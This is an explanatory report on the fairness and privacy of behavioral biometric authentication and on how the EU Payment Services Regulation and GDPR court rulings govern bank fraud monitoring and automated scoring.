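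At a rejection rate of 16.5%, someone who types 5,000 words in a working day would have about 820 of them rejected. Even if the system checked only one word every ten minutes for eight hours, it would reject about eight of the 48, and a day without any rejection would be extremely rare. A sensible operator would not lock an account because of one rejected word.

A better rule would test ten words at each check and flag the user only if at least six fail. If the errors were independent, a typical genuine user would have a 0.23% chance of being flagged at each check and about a 10% chance of being flagged at least once in a day of 48 checks. The rule would still catch an ordinary impostor almost every time, since the system rejects 95% of an impostor's words.

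The rule works much less well for people whose typing the system finds hard to recognize. The rates of 30% and 40% in this table are invented, but the rest follows from the same calculation:

| Share of a genuine user's words rejected | Chance of a flag at each check | Average flags per day |
|---|---|---|
| 16.5% | 0.23% | 0.1 |
| 30% | 4.7% | 2.3 |
| 40% | 16.6% | 8.0 |

The user in the last row has 2.4 times as many words rejected as the typical user but gets more than 70 times as many flags. Combining evidence reduces chance errors but can't remove a consistent mismatch between a person and the system. So if an operator tests single words and finds a modest gap between two groups, the gap in lockouts could still be very large.

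Errors also cluster in time. *Assentication* (2017) notes that a person's typing can change a lot within one session, for instance when they are tired or typing with one hand. Someone holding a baby or a telephone will type many words in a row unusually, so a rule that requires six failures out of ten will still flag them.

### Age and gender

Stragapede and colleagues broke down the winning system's accuracy by age and gender. On desktop keyboards, it was most accurate for men aged 18 to 26 (96.8%) and least accurate for women aged 45 to 79 (94.4%). On phones, it was most accurate for men aged 45 to 79 (97.4%) and least accurate for women aged 18 to 26 (95.0%). Accuracy was lower for women on average in both tests, but age had no consistent effect.

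One of the challenge's fairness measures divides the highest group accuracy by the lowest. When a system is right most of the time, this measure can hide differences in error rates that matter to the people it gets wrong. The accuracy ratio was 1.025 on both desktops and phones. On desktops, however, 5.6% of decisions were wrong for the worst group and 3.2% for the best, a ratio of 1.7. On phones, the ratio of error rates was 1.9.

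Accuracy combines false rejections with false acceptances, so the breakdown doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the system wrongly rejecting women. The oldest group includes both 46-year-olds and 79-year-olds and had only 164 members in the phone test, so its average could easily hide a problem that begins at 70.

The researchers conclude that the differences are small compared with those in face recognition but "not negligible". That seems fair for the winning system, but it isn't a finding about old age or disability.

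They also report the Skewed Impostor Ratio, which they had introduced in the 2023 benchmark. It measures whether the system has more trouble telling apart strangers of the same age or gender:

ratio = 100 × (average similarity of strangers in the same group / average similarity of strangers in different groups − 1)

If strangers of the same age get an average similarity score of 0.42 and strangers of different ages get 0.40, the ratio is 5%. A ratio of zero would mean that being in the same group makes no difference to the average score.

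The winning system scored 4.0% for age and 3.0% for gender on desktop keyboards, and about 5% for both on phones. A University of Tokyo researcher's system scored over 43% for both on phones but had the third-best equal error rate there, so a system can recognize individuals well while its scores strongly reflect their age and gender. The researchers suggest that the system's unusual design or score scaling may explain the high percentages.

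A high ratio is mainly a security problem, because it suggests that the system is more likely to accept an impostor of the victim's own age and gender. It doesn't measure how often genuine users are rejected, since the formula uses only strangers' scores.

Most studies are far smaller than the challenge, and a small study that finds no significant difference may have missed one. Suppose a touch study has 58 women and 58 men who each make one attempt, and the system rejects about 8% of genuine attempts. The rejection rates for women and men would have to differ by nearly 10 percentage points, such as 3% for one group and 13% for the other, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

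Real studies record many attempts by each person, which gives them more statistical power. How much more depends on how widely error rates vary between people. In *FETA*, the standard deviation of users' error rates was 5.6 points for left swipes and 7.2 for upward scrolls. At that level of variation, a comparison of two groups of 58 would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 3 to 4 points, but it would miss a 2-point gap at least half the time. A 2-point rise from 8% to 10% would mean a quarter more false rejections.

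For less common characteristics, the samples are even smaller. If 2% of people type with one hand, a study of 75 users has a 22% chance of including none of them. It would probably include one or two, which is too few to estimate an error rate for one-handed typists.

### Errors that recur for the same people

An average can also hide errors unrelated to any recorded group. Eberz, Rasmussen and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication*, studied 16 sets of biometric data and found that systematic errors, which recur for the same people, were very common. Eye-movement systems were especially prone to them, while errors in touch systems were spread more evenly among users.

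Their concern was security. A system that misses 5% of impostors' samples at random will soon catch every impostor through repeated checks, but one that always misses the same 5% of impostors will never catch them. The thesis that grew out of this work, *Security Analysis of Behavioural Biometrics for Continuous Authentication* (Eberz, 2018), also concentrates on attackers who consistently go undetected. Applying the argument to genuine users whom a system repeatedly rejects is a simple inference.

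Eberz and colleagues propose reporting the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if everyone has the same error rate and approaches 1 as the errors concentrate on fewer people. For 100 users with an average false rejection rate of 5%, the coefficient is 0 if everyone has that rate, and 0.9 if ten people have a rate of 50% and the other 90 are never falsely rejected.

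Researchers found that adding some distinctive features lowered a system's average error but made systematic errors considerably more common. An engineer who keeps every feature that improves the average may therefore make the system worse for a minority of users without noticing.

The Gini coefficient measures only how errors are distributed among users. If an improvement removes all errors for 90 users and changes nothing for the other ten, the coefficient rises although nobody is worse off. A similar effect may explain why the two most accurate systems in the Keystroke Verification Challenge were the least fair on a related measure. An operator should also look at the actual error rates, such as the false rejection rate of the worst-served 5% of users.

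The same study gives another reason to doubt published averages. In 13 of the 25 papers it examined, researchers either trained the system on samples from the impostors they later tested or picked training samples at random from the whole recording. Random selection lets the system learn from Friday's behavior before it is tested on Thursday's. In real data, these choices understated error rates by 63% and 81%. An understatement of 81% would make a true error rate of 10% appear as 1.9%.

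### Disability: little measurement, strong arguments

More than 20 million people in the United States have conditions that impair their arms, hands or fingers, according to a research project summary published by CPS-VO, a website for US government-funded research. The summary says designers usually create login methods with able-bodied users in mind. Yet there seems to be no published test of how often typing, touch or gait systems falsely reject disabled people.

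The closest evidence is indirect. Sanon's *Keystroke dynamics and fairness* treats left- and right-handed typists as groups whose error rates may differ. Entrants in a 2015 competition tried to identify people from normal and one-handed typing, but the volunteers were only simulating the loss of a hand, whereas someone who types with one hand every day has had years to develop a steady rhythm. A small experiment did include six people with impaired arms or hands, but it recognized them by tiny body movements caused by the heartbeat. Its average equal error rate was 4.0% immediately after training and 10.0% about two months later.

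*Usability of Biometric Authentication Methods for Citizens with Disabilities* compared fingerprint, eye and palm recognition with a PIN among users with and without vision or hearing disabilities. It found that checks requiring the user to hold a device in a particular position were harder to use for people with little or no sight. None of these methods is behavioral, but if a behavioral system flags a blind user by mistake and then asks for a check that requires positioning a device, that check may fail too.

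The Keystroke Verification Challenge asked its volunteers how many fingers they used to type, but many left the answer blank, and the researchers analyzed only age and gender. A follow-up on the people who did answer would take little work and would at least show whether typists who use few fingers get worse results.

Without measurements, this argument relies on how the systems work. Tremor can make key hold times irregular and cause accidental double presses. Embeddings of this typing would vary more than other people's, so if everyone has the same threshold, more of them would fall too far from the user's baseline to be accepted. Accessibility settings that ignore very short or repeated presses may help the user type, but they also change the input to the scoring software, so turning one on could make the user look like a different person.

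People who dictate their text may produce no keystrokes, and whole phrases appear at once. A typing system then has nothing to score, or it may register input that no one could have typed by hand. Operators who want to stop AI agents have reason to suspect that pattern, so a rule against software-generated text could lock out people who depend on software to write.

Switch devices let a person control a computer with one or two buttons, often by pressing one when the software highlights the right letter. The timing of the input then depends partly on the software's scanning speed. Two people who use the same program at the same speed may therefore have similar timing, which could cause false acceptances instead of false rejections. Disabled users would then get weaker protection, which is also unfair but much harder to notice than a locked account.

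Blind people who use a screen reader navigate pages with keyboard commands and listen before they act. On a phone, the screen reader replaces ordinary taps and swipes with its own gestures. The results for rare gestures in *FETA* suggest what could happen if the training data contain few examples of screen-reader gestures, although no one has measured this with screen-reader users. Gait recognition has a more basic limit because wheelchair users have no gait to record. Someone who uses a cane only on bad days also walks differently on those days.

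The symptoms of many conditions vary over time. Arthritis can be worse in the morning, and medication can change how steadily a person moves over a few hours. The system may have built its baseline during a week when symptoms were mild.

### Does a personal baseline solve the problem?

If a system compares each user only with their own past behavior, unusual typing should do no harm as long as it is stable. It might even help, because a distinctive person is harder to impersonate. A lifelong one-handed typist, for example, may well be easier to recognize than the average office worker.

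Results from the challenge partly support it. Giving each person their own threshold instead of a common one cut the winner's equal error rate from 3.3% to 0.8% on desktop keyboards and from 3.6% to 1.0% on phones. But Stragapede and colleagues set each threshold using the same 30 scores they used to measure the errors. A real system's thresholds have to be set before the correct answers are known, so these figures are a best case.

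A personal threshold also can't make variable behavior consistent. Suppose most users' samples lie within 0.3 of their baselines, while those of a user with tremor lie up to 0.7 away and impostors' samples are at least 0.5 away. A threshold of 0.5 would reject some of this user's genuine typing. Raising it to 0.7 would stop these rejections but also let in impostors whose samples fall between 0.5 and 0.7. The operator can choose the threshold, but until the system has better signals, this user will get either more interruptions or less security than others.

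Each person has their own baseline, but the same network produces everyone's embeddings. It learned which differences matter from its training data, and only 5.7% of the people in the challenge's desktop training set were 45 or older. It may treat timing patterns that are rare among young typists as noise. Nobody knows how much this matters, because the published results have no breakdown by disability.

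In the drift paper, ordinary volunteers typed the same password over 110 days, and the typing speed of two-thirds of them changed by a statistically significant amount. The paper argues that adapting to such change will make the system fairer to people who age or get injured. That is a reasonable hope, but the tests did not compare injured or disabled users with others.

The system's defense against slow attacks also limits the benefit. To stop an intruder from gradually shifting the baseline, the system scores each possible update by how well it separates genuine users from impostors, then subtracts a penalty that grows with the update's distance from a fixed reference point. The penalty also makes it harder for the model to follow someone whose disease is progressing, because slow decline and slow imitation can look the same in the data.

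The time at which a person types can also affect their score. In the password system, the day of the week was the most useful of 231 features, and the hour was sixth. The paper suggests that people type differently when they are tired on a Monday morning. Individual volunteers may also have tended to take part on particular days, in which case the network learned their timetables. Either way, a nurse on rotating shifts could score worse because her working hours change.

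Users need a way to update their personal baseline. Someone who has broken a wrist or changed medication could prove their identity by another method, then start a new baseline or switch behavioral scoring off for a while. An impostor could abuse these options, so the proof would have to be strong. An employee may also not want to tell the security department about a new diagnosis.

### What the profiles reveal

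*Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, an August 2026 audit, tested how much the embeddings from authentication models reveal about a person's gender by training simple classifiers to guess it. A snooping employer or a thief could do the same with access to the model and a set of examples from people of known gender. The attack may then work on people outside that set.

| Signal | Gender guessed correctly |
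|---|---|
| Voice | 86% to 95% |
| Eye gaze | 57% to 78% |
| Gait | 50% to 70% |
| Typing and touch | 61% to 69% |

The audit compares these figures with a 50% chance level, but some of its datasets contain more men than women. The dataset behind the 69% typing result had 60 men and 39 women, so always guessing "man" would be right about 61% of the time. Measured against that baseline, the embedding's gain was about 8 points rather than 19. By the same standard, several of the lowest gait and gaze results show no leak. The voice results are high enough that this correction doesn't change the conclusion.

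Low figures for typing are only partly reassuring. *Age, Gender and Operating Hand Estimation on Smart Mobile Devices* describes a method built to infer such attributes from keystroke timing. It reached 82.8% for gender, 87.7% for age and 95.5% for the hand used. An operator who keeps the raw timings can try similar methods later. If a right-handed employee suddenly starts using the left hand, the record may also indicate an injury.

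The audit also tried four methods of removing gender from the embeddings and measured what this did to recognition. These are some of the results:

| Signal and model | Gender guessed correctly, before and after | Equal error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Voice (ECAPA-TDNN) | 86.1% → 52.1% | 0.9% → 1.0% |
| Gait (FG-FCN) | 70.4% → 53.5% | 5.6% → 5.5% |
| Eye gaze (EKYT) | 77.8% → 69.9% | 8.8% → 8.8% |
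| Touch (BehaveFormer) | 62.0% → 50.0% | 15.4% → 16.2% |
| Typing (BehaveFormer) | 69.1% → 50.0% | 19.5% → 35.5% |

Voice leaked the most personal information, but that information was easy to remove. The audit attributes this to how the network arranges information. If gender occupies its own part of the embedding, software can remove it without affecting the rest. In typing and touch, gender and identity are often mixed, so removing gender also damages the identity information. In the typing example, removing gender nearly doubled the equal error rate, so a system that protected privacy this way would reject many more genuine users.

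But the touch result in the table shows that typing and touch are not hopeless. On the same touch data, however, the method that worked well for BehaveFormer made gender easier to guess from another model's embeddings, so an operator has to test a method on the system it runs.

Adding the phone's motion data to one touch model lowered its equal error rate from 8.1% to 6.9%, but it also raised the share of correct guesses from 62.7% to 65.5% for gender and from 64.2% to 66.2% for age. The changes are small, but they illustrate how reducing errors can make the stored profile more revealing.

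Removing gender from an embedding also doesn't make the system fair to men and women. The audit measured overall error rates, not whether the system rejected women more often than men before or after the change.

Typing data may also reveal a person's health, which is more sensitive than gender. Parkinson's disease slows movement and can cause tremor, and medical researchers have tried to detect it from keystroke timing. Software can also identify people who have trouble with a keyboard and suggest better settings. Both uses could help the typist, but an employer that stores the same timings for security could look for the same signs.

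A prediction of this kind could hurt people even if it were mostly wrong. Suppose an employer ran a test on 10,000 staff, 50 of whom had Parkinson's disease, and the test flagged 80% of them and 20% of everyone else. It would flag 40 people correctly and 1,990 wrongly. Only about one in 50 of those flagged would have the disease, yet all of them could suffer if a manager believed the result.

Typing can also link a person's separate accounts, which Stragapede and colleagues mention as a way to find people who use several accounts for harassment or disinformation. The winning system picked out one person's sentence from among 20 sentences by strangers 98% of the time on desktop keyboards. Finding one person among millions is much harder, but an organization that suspects a few employees of writing an anonymous complaint needs to search only those few, and the typing records it keeps for security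 could help it do so.

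## Payment fraud monitoring in banks and the EU Payment Services Regulation

Many banks already estimate how likely each payment is to be fraudulent by combining location, device and typing signals with a record of whom each customer pays, how much and when. A new EU law, the Payment Services Regulation, will require all banks and other payment companies to do this, and to refund customers for some of the frauds they miss.

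Only part of this monitoring is identity scoring. Sometimes a criminal, possibly with AI help, operates the account with stolen credentials, and sometimes the real customer sends the money because a criminal has deceived them. Arnal (2026), in *Sharing Fraud Intelligence Under the Payment Services Regulation*, points out that a bank may correctly identify a deceived customer and still process a fraudulent payment. Error rates for a whole fraud system are therefore a poor measure of how well it detects impostors. The rules on data, refusals and refunds matter for both kinds of fraud.

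### How a payment gets its score

Fraud makes up about 0.002% of the value of payments in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), or one euro in 50,000. Suppose that one payment in 50,000 is also fraudulent, and that a bank has estimated how much each warning sign multiplies the odds of fraud. The multipliers in this table are invented.

| Warning sign | Multiplies the odds of fraud by | Probability of fraud so far |
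|---|---|---|
| Payee is new to this customer | 8 | 0.016% |
| Amount is unusually large | 5 | 0.08% |
| Connection comes from a foreign network | 4 | 0.3% |
| Phone is new | 10 | 3.1% |
| Another bank has reported the payee's account | 20 | 39% |

A customer whose phone is stolen in Lisbon might buy a new one and use it to pay a 1,000-euro deposit on a flat, which would trigger the first four signs. The score would rise about 1,500-fold, but the payment would still be 97% likely to be genuine. The true probability may be higher, because one stolen phone can cause several of the signs. The last sign, by contrast, is evidence about the payee and doesn't depend on how regular the customer's life is.

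Behavior in the app, such as unfamiliar typing or an unusual route through the menus, can be a further sign of fraud. A bank may also skip a security check when the risk score is low. People with regular habits then get fewer interruptions, while people with irregular habits keep getting them.

### The case for monitoring

The reported value of payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose 20%, from 3.5 billion euros in 2023 to 4.2 billion in 2024, according to European Banking Authority and European Central Bank figures cited by Arnal. The fraud rate stayed about the same because the value of payments also grew.

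Monitoring can catch frauds that better logins can't. If a customer reads out a code to a criminal on the phone, the login looks normal, but a large transfer to a new payee may not. The customer's bank and the payee's bank each have only part of the evidence. The payee's bank can detect a mule account, which criminals use to pass on stolen money, because large sums arrive from strangers and leave within minutes.

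The fraud totals don't show how much monitoring prevents, because they don't include how much fraud there would have been without it. In June 2026, three large Spanish banks launched a shared service, FrauDfense Check, after a pilot that they say showed it could detect fraud worth millions of euros. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many genuine payments the service would have stopped.

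Phone companies can prevent some fraud by blocking scam calls and texts, without anyone having to profile bank customers or record how they type. Between March and November 2025, Spanish telephone companies blocked almost 135 million calls and more than 5 million text messages under new rules against impersonation. Finland's telecommunications authority reported that its measures stopped more than 200,000 scam calls a day at first. These figures don't measure prevented losses, so they can't replace an estimate of what bank monitoring achieves.

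### When the new rules apply

The regulation was not yet law on December 5, 2026. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a political deal in November 2025 (European Parliament, *Payment services deal*). The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) is the final compromise text of April 2026. The Council adopted its formal position on October 29 by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved the text on December 1, and The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) gives December 14 as the date of the final vote.

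The regulation enters into force 20 days after publication, and most of it applies 21 months later. If it is published in January 2027, banks will have to follow the monitoring rules from about November 2028. A wider requirement to check that a payee's name matches the account number applies six months later. The article numbers below come from the April text.

### What banks may and must use

Article 83 requires the payer's bank to monitor each payment before executing it, and the payee's bank to do so before releasing the money. Both must base their monitoring on earlier payments and online account access, so in practice they need a baseline for every customer.

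The payer's bank may use only these kinds of data, and only as far as necessary:

- information about the payer, including the behavior and surroundings typical of their normal use of their login credentials
- the account and its payment history
- the amount, currency, date, time, payment method and payee
- session data, such as the range of IP addresses, and device data, such as identifiers
- information about the payee, and information from other payment companies

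The list is closed, but most of its categories are broad and give only examples of what they include. A bank could therefore argue that a phone's satellite position counts as session data, or that the angle at which someone holds the phone counts as typical behavior.

The payee's bank has a shorter list, without session or device data. Suppose an impostor opens an account with a generated face and uses it to receive stolen money. When the money arrives, the bank can check the account's history and the payer's name, but the article doesn't list the device used to access the account. When the impostor sends the money on, the same bank becomes the payer's bank and can use the longer list.

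Banks don't have to use every signal they are allowed to use. They must consider at least the payment amount, lists of stolen credentials, known fraud scenarios and signs of malware. If the bank supplied the software the customer uses, it must also consider a log of that use and anything abnormal in it. A bank's own app seems to qualify, so some monitoring of behavior in the app is probably compulsory, though typing rhythm isn't among the listed signals.

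The European Data Protection Supervisor criticized an earlier draft in 2023, as did the European Data Protection Board in 2024. Both apply principles that the final text repeats: an organization should collect only the personal data it needs, use it only for its stated purpose, and delete it when that purpose ends. The closed list is useful by these standards, but its limits are loose.

The retention limit is weaker. A bank must delete monitoring data when it no longer needs them, and at the latest five years after the customer relationship ends. If a customer stays with a bank for 30 years, the outer limit for data from their first payment is 35 years. The necessity requirement should end storage much sooner, but the text doesn't set a shorter period for any kind of data. It justifies the five years by analogy with money-laundering records. A login from decades ago can't help much in recognizing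 a customer today. The Telenor researchers recommended only six to twelve months of login history, even for a service that wants strong protection.

Payment records can also reveal a person's religion, health or politics, for example through transfers to a mosque, a clinic or a political party. Article 80 allows payment companies to process such sensitive data where necessary for their services or for complying with the regulation. They must restrict reuse of the data, limit which staff can access it and record that access. These safeguards help protect against curious employees, but the bank can still hold the information.

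### What happens after a flag

A bank can demand a step-up check, suspend the payment and contact the customer, refuse the payment, or block the card or app. Freezing the whole account is the most drastic response, since it can also stop rent and wages.

Under Article 65, the payer's bank must suspend a payment if it has "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud. For an ordinary transfer, the bank must then explain the risk to the customer, make all reasonable efforts to reach them, and decide by the end of the next business day. If it refuses the payment, it must normally give specific reasons and explain any procedure for correcting the decision. It cannot charge a fee for a refusal based on suspected fraud.

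Under the same article, an unusual payment alone is not a justified reason to suspect fraud. This is the most important protection for people with irregular lives. A mismatch between the payee's name and account number isn't enough by itself either, which should help people whose names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet.

It is unclear how this sentence applies to a score. In the Lisbon example, all four of the customer's warning signs are departures from habit. She could reasonably argue that together they still show only that the payment was unusual. The bank could reply that the combination matches a known fraud, in which a criminal takes over an account from a new phone. The text sets no probability at which suspicion becomes justified, so supervisors or courts will probably have to decide.

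Instant transfers leave less time to correct a mistake. The bank has ten seconds to notify the customer of a refusal and doesn't have to contact them before deciding, so a phone call that could have cleared up the misunderstanding comes after the payment has failed. The bank could ask its questions in the app before the customer submits the order, but that only works if the bank doesn't suspect the app itself.

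When a bank blocks a card or app, Article 51 gives it two business days to check whether the reasons still hold. A traveler whose card stops working on Friday evening might wait until Tuesday. Banks must offer free human help with unblocking, at least during business hours. They must offer it in an official language of the country where they provide the service, so a recent migrant may have to argue the case in a language they are still learning.

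Article 51 also contains a simpler safeguard. If a customer remotely activates the bank's app on a new phone or remotely raises a spending limit, the change takes effect after four hours. The customer can shorten or switch off this delay, but only in advance. The woman in Lisbon might have to wait four hours before paying her deposit, which is annoying, but the default wait is the same for everyone and the bank can apply it without a record of anyone's habits.

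### Who pays when monitoring fails

Under the regulation, whether a bank must pay for a fraud depends mainly on what it checked, what it had reason to suspect and whom the criminal pretended to be.

| What went wrong | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The payer's bank can't prove that both banks monitored the payment | The payer's bank, which can recover the money from the other bank if that one failed |
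| The payer's bank had justified suspicions but didn't suspend the payment | The payer's bank |
| The payee's bank had "clear and incontrovertible" reasons for suspicion but released the money | The banks, not the payer |
| A criminal posed as the consumer's own bank, using its name or number | The consumer's bank, under certain conditions |
| A criminal posed as a relative or adviser, and neither bank had failed in its duties | Usually the customer |

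In the first three cases, a payer who acted fraudulently gets no protection. According to The Portugal Brief, a customer deceived by a fraudster posing as the bank must notify the bank without undue delay and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to refund the money or justify a refusal. It can refuse only if it has objective reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer, and it must first ask the customer what happened.

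Under Article 83, a bank is liable if it didn't monitor a payment or can't prove that it did, but not simply because its system missed a fraud. Under Article 65, if the system flagged a payment and the bank let it through, the flag may later serve as evidence that the bank had grounds for suspicion. The bank is therefore safest if it acts on every flag, even a weak one. It could raise the threshold to get fewer flags, but it would then pay for more of the frauds in which criminals pose as the bank.

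Banks face no matching penalty for stopping a genuine payment. Article 65 prohibits them from refusing a properly authorized payment without legal grounds, and supervisors can punish violations. But the April text from the Council of the EU also treats a refused order as never received for the purposes of its rules on late and failed payments. Those rules would otherwise make the bank responsible for charges and interest. A customer who misses a rent deadline because of a wrongful refusal may have a claim under national contract law, but would have to pursue it separately.

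### Why a bank may block too much

A bank that wants to minimize its costs should block a payment when the expected cost of letting it through is higher than the expected cost of stopping it. Let p be the probability of fraud. If a missed fraud costs the bank 1,000 euros and a wrong block costs it 5 euros in staff time, it should block when

1,000 × p > 5 × (1 − p)

which means when p is above 5/1,005, or about 0.5%. At that threshold, 199 of 200 blocked payments would be genuine.

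When the bank blocks a genuine payment, the customer also loses something, such as an hour on the phone or a late fee. If this brings the total cost of a wrong block to 50 euros, the threshold should be 50/1,050, or 4.8%. The payment from Lisbon, at 3.1%, falls between the bank's own threshold and this one. Blocking it saves the bank money on average, but the bank and its customers together lose more than they save.

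If a bank lets through 10,000 payments of 1,000 euros, each with a 1% probability of fraud, the 100 expected frauds cost 100,000 euros. If it blocks them all, the 9,900 wrong blocks cost the bank only 49,500 euros, but cost the bank and its customers together 495,000 euros.

Liability changes the threshold the bank uses, but not the right threshold. If the customer bears the fraud loss and the bank spends 20 euros on handling the complaint, the bank's threshold is 5/25, or 20%, and it lets through many payments it should stop. If the law makes the bank refund the 1,000 euros, its threshold falls to 0.5%, and it stops many payments it should let through. The right threshold stays near 4.8% in both cases because the combined cost of a fraud is still about 1,000 euros.

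Refund rules can therefore correct one mistake and create the opposite one. The law could bring the two thresholds together by making the bank pay the customer 45 euros for each wrong block, but the April text includes no such payment. Competition may partly discourage wrong blocks, since customers who can't use their money may move to another bank, but someone who has difficulty opening an account can't threaten to leave.

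The bank's threshold also depends on the size of the payment, and falls to 0.05% for a refundable payment of 10,000 euros. People who rarely move large sums will face this lower threshold when they buy a car or pay for a funeral, which is also when their payments look least like their baseline.

The cost also varies widely between customers, even if it averages 50 euros. If a failed payment would make someone lose a flat, and the total harm was 500 euros, the right threshold for that payment would be 33%. A bank can't know every customer's situation, but it can ask customers about theirs.

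Asking the customer is often the best response. Suppose a question costs 5 euros in everyone's time and stops 80% of frauds. With the other costs unchanged, the bank should let a payment through if the probability of fraud is below about 0.6%, ask if it is between 0.6% and 18%, and block only above 18%. For the Lisbon payment, asking has an expected cost of about 11 euros, compared with 31 for letting it through and 48 for blocking it. The 80% figure is optimistic when a criminal is coaching the customer by phone, so banks would need to test how well their questions work. Still, the calculation supports the procedure for ordinary transfers, in which the bank suspends the payment and contacts the payer before deciding. It also shows what customers lose when instant payments leave no time to ask.

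### When banks share suspicions

Article 83a requires payment companies to join arrangements for sharing fraud information. A company must share data when doing so is necessary to detect fraud and the company has objectively justified reasons to suspect one of its users. It may pass on details of the payment and account, along with the reasons for its suspicion. The explanatory part of the regulation limits this sharing to the suspected payment, not those before or after it.

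The article excludes the behavior and surroundings typical of a payer's normal logins. This is a strong protection, because a bank can't send the typing profile it keeps for recognizing a customer to every other bank under these arrangements. Arnal regards the exclusion as important but worries that fixed categories will make it hard to share new warning signs as fraud changes. That drawback seems acceptable for behavioral profiles, because people whose typing profiles leak can't easily change how they type, as they could change a stolen password.

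A wrong suspicion can still spread from one bank to another. Banks must jointly assess the privacy risks before they set up a sharing arrangement, and they may keep the information they receive for at most five years after the suspected payment. They also may not close an account, or later turn someone away, solely because of information from another bank that they haven't assessed. This should prevent an automatic blacklist, but much depends on what counts as an assessment. The article sets no minimum, while the explanatory part refers to a detailed investigation before a bank withdraws its services. A quick look by an employee might satisfy the article but fall short of the explanatory part.

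Arnal's main concern is that the regulation leaves the details to many separate systems. France has a national register of suspicious accounts, which focuses on account numbers rather than holders' names. The Netherlands has an alert system for confirmed or suspected incidents, and private networks operate across borders. An alert in one country may rest on much weaker evidence than an alert in another. If a bank multiplies the odds of fraud by 20 for both, the weaker one will cause it to stop more genuine payments. The article also sets no deadline for withdrawing a mistaken alert, although general data protection law gives people a right to correct inaccurate data.

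Separate anti-money-laundering rules also allow payment companies to exchange data on suspicious payments in partnerships that include financial intelligence units and police. This may help catch organized criminals, but a suspicion raised by an unusual payment can then end up in a police file, which is a much more serious consequence than a failed transfer.

### Migrants, travelers and money-laundering checks

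Judging by how the scoring works, some customers are likely to face more false flags than others. People who have just moved to a country have short payment histories and many new payees, those who support relatives in several countries send money abroad more often, and seasonal workers receive and spend money irregularly. Only the banks' own records could show how often they stop these customers' payments.

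Article 82 of the Payment Services Regulation requires payment companies to report fraud statistics, including the number and value of refunds they paid and refused. The required statistics don't include the number of genuine payments they stopped or any breakdown by nationality, ethnic origin or disability. A bank could comply with the article while stopping migrants' genuine payments five times as often as other people's.

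Article 88 requires banks to offer disabled customers a suitable way to perform strong customer authentication, the law's version of two-factor authentication. The method must be free, and it generally can't depend on owning a smartphone. The article covers logging in and approving payments, but not the behavioral scoring that runs in the background. A customer with a tremor can ask for a different way to log in, but the article gives her no right to have the bank ignore her unsteady typing.

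Many complaints about frozen accounts concern money-laundering checks, in which the bank asks where the money comes from and whether its movements make sense for the customer. The bank may already be sure who the customer is. A fingerprint or a code can confirm identity, but it can't show where 5,000 euros from abroad came from. Findings that banks question migrants more often about foreign transfers would therefore be evidence of unequal treatment, but not a false rejection rate for impostor detection.

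A bank that suspects an impostor can usually explain the problem to the customer and ask for proof of identity, but if it suspects money laundering, the law often forbids it to reveal that it has made a report or is analyzing the case. The two-day review in Article 51 applies to a blocked card or app and does not limit how long a bank may freeze an entire account under money-laundering law.

The new text links the two systems at the payee's bank. If that bank suspects that incoming money comes from fraud, it can return the money, relying on its duty under money-laundering law not to process suspicious transactions. The payer's bank must then tell the payer that the money is being returned to prevent fraud. The same paragraphs do not require anyone to tell the payee. A worker whose wages are sent back could therefore hear about it from the employer before hearing from the bank.

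### What the European Banking Authority will decide

The European Banking Authority must draft the technical requirements for transaction monitoring within a year of the regulation's entry into force, and the European Commission then adopts them. If the regulation enters into force in early 2027, banks will have the drafts in early 2028, several months before they have to comply. The authority will also set the conditions under which payments with low fraud scores can skip strong customer authentication, and specify which fraud statistics payment companies report.

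These standards could make behavioral monitoring more common. According to the explanatory part of the regulation, the authority is to build on "environmental and behavioural characteristics" related to customers' payment habits. A bank that currently looks only at amounts and payees may have to study its customers more closely.

The authority must consider security, personal data, competition and accessible means of payment, and balance fraud risk against the consumer's experience. The list doesn't include wrongly stopped payments or equal treatment as separate points, but it doesn't prevent the authority from requiring banks to measure how often they flag genuine payments. The authority could also add blocked genuine payments to the statistics that banks must report. Banks could easily calculate an overall rate, since they already learn from customers' responses which suspicions were mistaken.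 Rates by group would require sensitive data, but independent researchers could study a sample under strict access rules.

If the authority doesn't ask for these figures, the next scheduled opportunity is the Commission's review of the fraud rules. The Commission must carry out that review seven years after the regulation enters into force, which would be in about 2034.

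## European court rulings on automated scores: SCHUFA and Dun &amp; Bradstreet Austria

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts important decisions that software makes about people, so a customer whose bank blocks a genuine payment doesn't have to wait for a review in 2034 to challenge the block. The GDPR applies to employers, online platforms and many public authorities as well as banks.

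Applying it is harder when a bank or employer buys its identity scores from a vendor. The vendor can say it only supplies a number, and the client can say it doesn't know how the vendor calculated it. The Court of Justice of the EU, the EU's highest court, has dealt with this problem in two cases about credit scores: *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

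Both cases concerned credit scores, which predict whether someone will repay a debt, while an identity score estimates whether the right person is using an account now. But the court's reasoning depends largely on how companies use a score, and a bank can use both kinds in the same way.

### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In SCHUFA, the court read this as a prohibition in principle, so an organization can violate it even if nobody objects. The prohibition applies only when there is a decision, it is solely automated, and its effect is legal or similarly significant.

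The prohibition has three exceptions:

- The automated decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorizes it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has given explicit consent.

An organization that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. According to the court, these include the same three rights, sound statistical methods, and measures to minimize errors and prevent discrimination.

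Even when an exception applies, the organization must follow the rest of the GDPR. It needs a lawful basis for using the data and must be able to show that it complies with the regulation's principles.

### SCHUFA: when a score is itself a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. The company told her her score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

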